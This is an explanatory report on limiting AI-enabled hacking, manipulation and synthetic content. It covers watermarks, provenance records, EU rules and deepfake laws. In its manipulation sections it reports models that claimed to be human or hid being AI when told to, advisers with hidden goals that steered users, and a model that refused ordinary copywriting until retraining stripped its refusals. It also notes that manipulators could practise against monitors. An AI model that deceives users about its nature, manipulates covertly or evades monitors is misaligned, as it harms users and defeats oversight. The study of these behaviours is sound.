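Suppose defenders find 90 per cent of the flaws that attackers could use, patch 80 per cent of those, and half of users install each patch in time. This closes 36 per cent of the openings. A model that found every flaw would raise this to 40 per cent, while getting every user to install the patches in time would raise it to 72 per cent. Better AI mostly increases the share of flaws found, unless it also helps people write and install patches.

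Users also have less and less time to install patches. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. Attackers also study patches, so a wave of AI-assisted patches could make people who don't install them less safe than before. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, whereas the software industry usually allows 90 days before publishing details. The shorter deadline could speed up repairs, but it could also give attackers the details while a slow maintainer is still working on a fix.

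The balance therefore probably differs widely between organisations. A browser maker with paid engineers and automatic updates can find a flaw, fix it and protect most of its users within days. A small water utility may run old equipment that it can't easily shut down to update, or that no longer receives patches. Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be hit especially hard. Skilled attackers may once have considered them not worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort needed to attack them.

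Besides finding flaws, AI companies can help these organisations fix them and strengthen their defences. OpenAI says its hands-on support has let water system teams check their settings and repair flaws without interrupting service. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second login check, tightening default settings and keeping detailed logs. None of these measures is new or needs an advanced model, but a utility without security staff still has to find someone to set them up and read the logs.

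## Why manipulation is hard to limit

Software that screens for hacking can look for something definite, such as code that breaks into a server. Manipulation often contains nothing so definite, because it can use the same words as honest advice.

### A conversation in which everything is true

Suppose a man asks his bank's chatbot whether he should move his savings into a fund. The chatbot replies that the fund grew by 9 per cent last year, while his savings account paid 3 per cent. He asks if the fund is risky. The chatbot answers that every investment carries some risk, and that 40,000 of the bank's customers already hold this one. When he hesitates, it mentions that the joining fee goes up on Friday.

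All of this is true, but the chatbot has left out that the fund lost 30 per cent the year before, so anyone who held it for both years is still down about 24 per cent. It has also not mentioned that the bank earns a commission on each sale.

A filter that checks one message at a time would find nothing to block. The conversation is misleading because of the missing year, the bank's aim and what the man doesn't know, and none of these appears in any message. An investor who had just read the fund's full history could have received the same messages without being misled. A filter that checked the whole conversation might detect that the man never got a proper answer about risk, but it would need the fund's record and the bank's instructions to the chatbot to identify what was wrong with the answer.

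The harm can also build up slowly. A companion chatbot might remark about once a week that a user's sister doesn't seem to appreciate her. Any one remark could be sympathy. After a year the user may have stopped calling her sister, though no single message caused it. To find the pattern, the developer would have to store and connect months of private conversations, which many users would reasonably object to. Filters are still useful against crude manipulation, such as threats.

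### Where companies and the EU draw the line

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability, but OpenAI dropped it from the second version in April 2025. That version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, not already possible with tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

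OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't fit its framework's criteria and that many of the risks of persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. The conclusion follows fairly naturally from the criteria, since nobody knows how to convert a ten-point shift in opinion into a number of deaths, but these may not be the right criteria for persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company will instead rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

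The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regretted the removal of what he considered one of the best parts of the original framework. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher defended the change in the same article, partly because manipulation is hard to test before release.

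That defence is weaker now that Google DeepMind runs such tests. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and this would probably cause severe harm beyond what people could do without generative AI. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to give earlier warning. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses the model more closely, and may then add safeguards or, if it judges the risk acceptable, raise the alert threshold.

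Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied an earlier version of this rule. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulating people than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and it stayed below the alert threshold. The assessment counts outcome harm, such as lost money, but not process harm. It also has to extrapolate from small bonuses in an experiment to severe harm in society. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

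OpenAI has meanwhile put manipulation back on a list of risks, though in a less demanding framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the EU, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The threshold for severe harm is much lower, and a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses meets it. But the framework defines three levels of capability for hacking and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

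The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers of the most capable models. Article 5 of the AI Act is binding and covers anyone who sells or uses an AI system in the EU.

| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Nothing, because it no longer covers persuasion | Usage rules and misuse investigations apply instead |
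| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No set level of capability; mainly signs of misuse after release | OpenAI investigates and contains the incident |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Tests and expert judgement that a model could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | Stronger safeguards, a written safety case and tighter security for the model's parameters |
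| EU code of practice | The model belongs to the most capable class, even if nobody has seen it manipulate anyone | The developer assesses the risk and keeps it below a level that it has set itself |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | A system uses manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a decision and cause, or probably will cause, significant harm | The practice is illegal, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

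Article 5 applies whether a system is meant to distort people's behaviour or only has that effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the bank meant to mislead anyone. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot seriously impaired the man's ability to make an informed choice, and that he wouldn't have bought the fund otherwise. A randomised trial could show whether the chatbot made people more likely to buy the fund on average, but not whether this man would have bought it without speaking to the chatbot.

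### Refusals and later training

Developers can train a model to refuse to argue for harmful beliefs, but GPT-5.2 was the only one of the four models in Costello and colleagues' last conspiracy experiment that mostly refused. A false conspiracy theory is also an easy case for refusal, because the model can recognise that the claim is false. On taxes or immigration, where both sides are legitimate, nearly every model has argued for whichever side researchers chose. Refusals can therefore stop a model from supporting some bad causes, but they do little to prevent dishonest arguments for acceptable ones.

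Refusals can also be both too broad and too easy to remove. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already altered to refuse less. It still refused to make a text more persuasive, which is an ordinary task for a copywriter. After the researchers trained it on text from conspiracy websites, it complied.

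The researchers then trained the model on persuasive arguments, and after that on pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's minds more than the other. To test each stage, they had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model, which means that the average reader moved further than about 62 per cent of the conspiracy-trained model's readers. Training on the pairs added only 0.03 standard deviations. With about 167 people in each group, the true effect of this last stage could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2 or slightly more.

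This is roughly the reverse of the *Science* trial, where a reward model helped but imitation training had no clear benefit. The different starting points may explain some of the conflict. A model that has just learned to imitate conspiracy websites is probably bad at arguing about school funding or the Supreme Court, so training on good arguments may have partly restored that ability. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did, which suggests reading a single text is a much weaker test than a conversation. Neither study gives developers a reliable way to make a model less persuasive while keeping it useful.

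### Labels and honest answers about being an AI

If a model can't be made safe, telling people they are dealing with one may do little to protect them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which messages kept influencing people despite labels saying that the messages were written by AI or might be biased. In the chatbot trials on real elections, participants also knew in advance that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still did.

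Readers can learn from a label that an AI wrote a message, but not what the message leaves out. Information about the speaker's motives may be more useful. In an experiment on economic beliefs, ChatGPT persuaded people less after they had read that it was politically biased. However, such a warning could also turn people against an accurate source.

Knowing that the speaker is a machine matters more when the lie is about being human, as in a romance scam. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by AISI, examined whether models admit to being AI. The researchers asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a person, and collected 3,152 questions in five languages. Only 31 per cent of the questions were direct. Others included requests to join a video call and questions about whether the speaker was married. Direct questions were especially rare in dating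 scenarios, probably because people didn't want to insult a real match.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a customer service agent. The text models said they were AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, and the speech models between 10 and 57 per cent. Evasive answers counted as failures, so a model with a low score didn't necessarily claim to be human. The wording of the question affected the result more than the choice of model did.

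These rates are for models with no instructions about disclosure. AISI took the models that had disclosed most often and found that adding one sentence, "Never say you are AI", cut their rates to between 3 and 27 per cent. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne found that all eight leading models tested obeyed instructions to hide that they were AI, and that seven claimed to be human without any such instruction when this helped with their task. A scammer would add the sentence. Developers could train models to ignore it, but most people would still not find out they were talking to an AI if models answered direct questions honestly but not indirect ones.

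### Teaching people and warning them

Fan and colleagues tried to prepare people for manipulation by AI. They built LLMimic, a game in which the player acts as a language model in training, predicting words, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that people prefer. The game also shows how a model can learn to use emotional appeals. The 274 participants, all in the United States, either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money with no good reason, or recommended hotels.

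The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. If half of the people who watched the video were persuaded, about 37 per cent of the players would be. The result is only just statistically significant, and the true reduction in the odds could be from 4 to 65 per cent. The persuasion attempt also came soon after the game, so the experiment doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

Players were also less likely to give to the charity, so the game may have made them warier in general. Among people who did pay, players gave more than non-players to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot that had no good reason to ask ($43.18 against $60.82). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that players could tell the two apart. This evidence is weak because the game also changed who paid, so the payers in the two groups may have been different kinds of people.

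A warning during the conversation had a larger effect. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 120 people in which a second model read the conversation and privately alerted the user to possible manipulation. Participants chose a job candidate, an investment fund or a business strategy, or decided which files a coding assistant could open. In half of the conversations, the AI adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest fee.

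With the warden, people did what the manipulative adviser was steering them to do 30.4 per cent of the time, down from 65.4 per cent without it, although the warden was the weaker model. It helped least in the hiring task, where the reduction of 19 percentage points wasn't statistically significant. This may be because an adviser can favour the weaker candidate just by choosing which real strengths to mention, as the bank's chatbot did with the fund. The manipulative adviser also never saw the warnings, but a real manipulator could practise against the same warden until it stopped issuing them.

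When advisers were honest, the warden sometimes raised false alarms, and people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. Most conversations are presumably honest, so this harm could outweigh the benefit. If 1 in 100 were manipulative, the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones in 10,000 conversations. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the warden does more good than harm only when at least about a fifth of conversations are manipulative.

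That calculation is somewhat harsh, because some of the "spoiled" decisions were sensible. With the coding assistant, for example, people often offered to share a single file instead of a whole folder. Losing one's savings to manipulation is also much worse than being too cautious about a good fund. Still, a warden makes more sense for someone about to send money to a stranger than for every conversation with a chatbot.

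### Advocacy and health advice

A broader objection to strict limits on persuasion is that they would suppress a lot of speech that people value, partly through false alarms. Charities persuade people to donate, and doctors persuade patients to take their medicine. A rule against changing minds would also ban the chatbot that talked people out of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning apply to honest campaigns as well as deceitful ones. They probably hinder a small campaign group more than a large party, which can pay people to write its messages.

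Rules about how someone persuades, the usual answer to this problem, are hard to write because emotional language doesn't reliably indicate manipulation. King contrasts an AI that gives a person facts for a good healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful one. Her cases are easy to tell apart because the method and the result are both good in the first and both bad in the second. But a doctor who truthfully tells a smoker about lung cancer also uses fear, and the bank's chatbot misled its customer in a calm tone. A rule against emotional language would therefore prohibit the doctor's warning but allow the chatbot's misleading statements.

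A rule against covert aims and deceit works better in both cases. It would allow the doctor's warning, which is true and has an obvious aim. It would require the bank to disclose its commission and its chatbot to answer the question about risk honestly. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one about effects on people's reasoning, because a hidden aim often appears in the operator's instructions to the model. The developer of a closed model can check those instructions, although a careful operator could leave the aim out and supply only favourable facts.

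The rule would still permit a lot of one-sided persuasion. Costello and colleagues' model, for example, could promote conspiracy theories even when it had to keep to accurate arguments. This may be acceptable in politics, because opponents can supply the missing facts. But a person asking a chatbot about savings or medicine usually doesn't hear the other side, so the case for requiring the chatbot to volunteer the important risks is stronger. Many countries already require this of human financial advisers.

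## Why synthetic content is hard to limit

The developer of a video generator can refuse a request for a misleading video or mark the output, and the platform where the video is posted can label it or take it down. But a forger can look for companies that do none of this.

### Refusing the request

Most misleading content starts with a request that looks harmless. The fake recruiters of MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE needed portraits of friendly professionals, which a web designer might also want for a brochure. A fraudster cloning an executive's voice asks for the same service as a patient trying to get their old voice back. The developer can require proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning, but it can't find out how a customer will use a portrait of someone who doesn't exist.

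Sexual images are easier to refuse, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make one of a real person without consent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the ban if the system is meant for this, or if the developer lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system.

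The ban may not cover many of the pictures Grok made of women in bikinis, which were humiliating but did not show intimate parts. It also exempts developers whose systems make banned images only after "significant technical modification". If someone else retrains a developer's open-weight generator to produce nudes and publishes the result, that person breaks the ban but the developer probably doesn't, so the authorities have to find whoever retrained it.

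### A watermark made of word choices

A developer that accepts a request can still watermark the output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple early watermark for text. A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every possible next token and picking from those with high scores. Before each pick, the software uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then adds a small bonus to every green token's score. The division changes at each step, so no word becomes suspiciously common.

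Anyone with the key can redo the divisions and count the green tokens, without needing the model. In ordinary text, about half will be green by chance. If G of a text's T tokens are green, the distance from chance in standard deviations is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, when chance would give 100, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high about one time in 70,000. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a more general formula for green lists that aren't half the vocabulary.

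The same proportion of green tokens is much weaker evidence of a watermark in a short text. If 13 of 20 tokens are green, z is only 1.3, and about 13 per cent of unmarked texts would score at least as high. A larger bonus strengthens the signal but also pushes the model towards words that fit less well.

Some text can barely be watermarked, however long it is. After "Barack", the next word is nearly always "Obama", whatever its colour. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) describes a stricter version of the scheme that forbids red tokens altogether, which can spoil a text when the expected word is red. If the scheme instead gives green tokens a bonus, the model still writes "Obama", but that choice is no evidence of a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, also notes that a watermark cannot influence a near-certain choice.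 Quotations and short factual answers are therefore hard to watermark.

### SynthID

Pictures have much more room for a watermark, because software can slightly change millions of pixel values without anyone noticing. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the system Google uses. One neural network, the encoder, adds a faint pattern to a finished picture, and another, the decoder, later looks for it. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can be used with any generator. The pattern can also carry a short message, which Google can adapt to different models and uses. For video, SynthID marks the individual frames, and for sound it adds a signal that people can't hear.

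The operator has to set the confidence threshold at which the decoder reports a mark, and decide when it should give no answer. If the threshold is too strict, the decoder misses marked pictures that have changed since they were made, but if it is too loose, the decoder reports marks in real photographs. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag 100,000 of a billion unmarked pictures.

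*Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as Google's partners on SynthID. Their partnership could make suspicious pictures easier to check, since people usually don't know which company's detector to try.

A positive result shows only that AI made or altered at least part of a file, but many people will assume it shows more. A photographer who uses AI to remove a lamp post from a genuine picture may end up with a marked file. Marks can also disappear by accident, and people can remove them on purpose. A public detector helps voters and journalists, but it also lets forgers check their work before publishing it.

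### What a signature proves

A provenance record is a signed statement attached to a file. The main standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition that calls its records Content Credentials. When a generator, camera or editing program saves a file, it writes a record of how the file was made, computes a hash (a short code that changes if the file's contents change), and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares the record to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file.

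| | Watermark | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the pixels, the sound or the choice of words | In data attached to the file |
| What it shows when present | AI made or altered at least part of the content | Whose key signed the record, and that nobody has changed it since |
| What it leaves open | Whether the alteration matters | Whether the signed statements are true |
| How well it lasts | Developers design it to survive ordinary handling | It is easily lost when software saves a new copy |

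Signing a recording doesn't rule out a staged scene. If an actor playing a politician confesses to taking a bribe in front of a camera that signs its recordings, the signature will be valid, but viewers may still be misled.

*SynthID-Image* notes that data attached to a file is often lost by accident and is trivial to remove. Make Influence, a marketing company, reports that most large social platforms drop C2PA records from uploaded files, even when they have just used the record to apply a label. If someone downloads the file and posts it on another site, that site has no record to read. A developer can guard against this by adding a watermark that software can use to find a stored copy of the record. C2PA calls the combination of record and watermark "Durable Content Credentials".

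### Files without a mark

A missing mark is weak evidence that a file is authentic. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 suspicious clips, half of them fake. If 60 per cent of the fakes come from generators that mark their output, and the mark survives in 90 per cent of those, 27 fakes will carry one. The other 23 are among the 73 unmarked clips, so an unmarked clip still has about a 32 per cent chance of being fake.

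That is optimistic because it assumes forgers don't deliberately avoid marks. If they do, and only 5 of the 50 fakes carry one, an unmarked clip still has a 47 per cent chance of being fake, so the newsroom has learned almost nothing by checking it.

Open-weight generators make marks easy to avoid. A company that runs a generator on its own computers can mark every file before the customer receives it, but people who run a downloaded model control the software around it and can decide whether it marks anything. A developer can try to build the watermark into the model itself, but users can modify the model too. Signatures have a similar weakness because users may be able to extract the signing key from a program on their own computer.

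Three of the seven generators that Shykula and colleagues tested were open-weight, including the one whose clips students could not tell from real footage. Detection software could in principle catch unmarked fakes, but it performs poorly on output from generators it was not trained on.

### Article 50 and its code of practice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new AI systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

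Another part of Article 50 covers deployers, those who use the systems. According to the European Commission, they must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The AI Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so someone who makes a deepfake as a private prank has no duty to disclose it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

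The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. It concludes that in most cases no single technique is good enough, so companies that sign the code must use both a signed record and a watermark for images, sound and video. Plain text can't carry attached data, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. The companies must also provide a free detector, although they may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts because the results can mislead. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that currently meets the code's requirements for signed records.

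The code is weaker once a file leaves the provider's control, because it only encourages platforms to preserve the attached data. It makes signing voluntary for developers that publish a model without a finished system around it. Providers of open-source systems need only tell users in the documentation not to remove the marks. These provisions place the lightest obligations on the generators that are easiest to misuse, though this is hard to avoid if open-source software is to stay open.

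The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image generators. In September the list did not include xAI, Midjourney or Stability AI. The law also applies to companies that don't sign, and they have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate. The deadline for older systems passed only days ago, so it is too early to judge compliance.

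### How often platforms show a label

A mark in a file helps most viewers only if the platform reads it and shows them a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has tested twice whether platforms do this. In one test, reported in October 2025, it published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

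The second test, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content, and the three companies whose tools Indicator used had publicly committed to marking it. The platforms presumably label a smaller share of all the synthetic content people upload, since some of it comes from generators that add no marks.

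Much of the failure seems to come from companies using different kinds of marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. But Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI had recorded the images' origin in a data field that the other platforms apparently didn't check. This should be fairly easy to fix, and the EU code may help by encouraging companies to use the same standard. Instagram's low score is harder to excuse, because Meta owns both Instagram and one of the tools.

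Labels also don't prevent all of the harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, many viewers who accepted that a confession was fake were still influenced by it. When a platform labels only some fakes, viewers may also think the unlabelled ones are more likely to be real.

### Removal within 48 hours

Victims of nonconsensual sexual images mostly want the images removed, and US law now gives them a right to removal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the consent of the person shown, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces the rules for platforms. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

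The 48-hour deadline starts only when the victim, or someone acting for them, makes a request, so somebody has to find the image first, and copies can spread in the meantime. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated for Grok, one account could post more than half a million sexualised images in 48 hours. The duty to remove copies also covers only identical ones. According to the National Law Review, the FTC has advised platforms to use hashing, which lets software recognise an image the platform has already removed. Hashing spares victims from reporting the same image repeatedly, but only on platforms that use it.

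The Act covers an AI-made image only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from a real one, so it may not cover a crude fake that still humiliates the person shown. The Act could also lead platforms to remove too much, because a platform risks a fine for leaving an image up too long but isn't liable for removing lawful material in good faith.

The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each removal request a number and let victims track its progress. Such records would also show how often platforms meet the deadline. Federal law sets no comparable deadline for other kinds of misleading content, and platforms can remove it very late. In October 2025 Indicator identified 55 false or misleading YouTube videos about police officers getting their comeuppance. YouTube removed 13 channels in response, but the videos had already drawn hundreds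 of millions of views.

### Election deepfakes and free speech

The United States has no federal law on deepfakes in political advertisements, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), from Axios, counted 29 states with their own laws in effect in August 2026. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set number of days before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. Most of the other states with laws require a disclaimer, but only 27 per cent of the AI advertisements researchers had found by mid-October 2026 carried one.

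Courts have blocked several of these laws, though for different reasons.

| State law | What it did | Latest ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2655 | Required platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report | Struck down, August 2025 | Federal law shields platforms from liability for users' posts |
| California, AB 2839 | Let people sue over "materially deceptive" election content | Permanently blocked, August 2025 | It discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker |
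| Hawaii | Restricted deepfakes that risked harming a candidate | Struck down, January 2026 | It regulated speech by its subject and went beyond fraud and defamation |
| Montana | Restricted AI deepfakes in elections | Blocked for the plaintiffs only, September 2026 | Probable discrimination by viewpoint |
| Minnesota | Bans deepfakes meant to influence an election | Still enforceable, February 2026 | One challenger waited 16 months to ask for a halt, and the other had no standing to sue |

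The ruling on AB 2655 rested on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The court therefore didn't decide whether requiring platforms to remove deepfakes violates free speech. California has appealed, and the law's opponents are also arguing that it violates free speech, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

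*Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court, E.D. California, 2025), the ruling on AB 2839, concerns free speech. The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of a candidate, and the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) reports that the law applied to all materially deceptive election content and let any viewer sue, so a satirist could have been sued by anyone who disliked the joke.

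Hawaii's law failed for a related reason. US law allows people to sue over fraud and defamation, but Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* reports that Hawaii's law also prohibited speech that merely carried a "risk of harming" a candidate. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that a judge in Montana sided with a political action committee accused of breaking that state's law. Other campaigners there still have to obey it. Courts refused to halt Minnesota's ban during a lawsuit because one challenger, a state legislator, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). They also found that the other challenger, Kohls, lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Neither reason concerns free speech, so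 the ruling isn't evidence that such bans are constitutional.

A narrower law, such as one against faking a candidate's words to defraud donors, would have a better chance in court. But it would miss most political deepfakes, including the Republican advertisement in which a fake James Talarico read real posts and added invented comments. Courts are also slow compared with campaigns. The challenge to Hawaii's law took about seven months, while a deepfake released the weekend before an election has its effect on voters within days.

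### Signing real recordings instead

Marking fakes requires cooperation from people who may want to deceive, while signing real recordings requires it from people who want to be believed, such as press photographers, who have good reason to keep the signed record intact. C2PA's standard also supports signing real recordings. A camera signs the picture when it takes it, editing programs add their changes to the record, and the record can link the published version to its publisher and potentially back to its source, according to IPTC.

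The equipment is spreading slowly. Sony's system for verifying news pictures was initially limited to still images, high-end cameras and selected news agencies, according to the Wikipedia article *Content Credentials*. YouTube has a "captured with a camera" label for unedited video from compatible cameras. C2PA announced that the standard has also covered live video since early 2026. But every program and platform between the camera and the viewer has to preserve the record. In a June 2026 analysis cited by Make Influence, RAND considered this essential to C2PA's success.

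Signing works best where someone will check the signature, as in a court or newsroom. Marking is more useful for the huge amount of synthetic content whose makers don't mean to deceive anyone and have no reason to avoid marks. Marking sometimes helps catch deceivers too, as it did with the fake recruiters' photographs. Companies can do both, and the same kind of C2PA record can identify a picture as a photograph or as AI-generated.

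Signing real recordings also has a drawback that marking fakes doesn't. As long as few recordings are signed, a missing signature means little. If most news footage were signed, viewers would have some reason to doubt unsigned footage, and an official caught on video could point to the missing signature to cast doubt on the recording. This would hurt people who film abuses on phones too old to sign recordings, and people who leave out the signature because they fear it could identify them.
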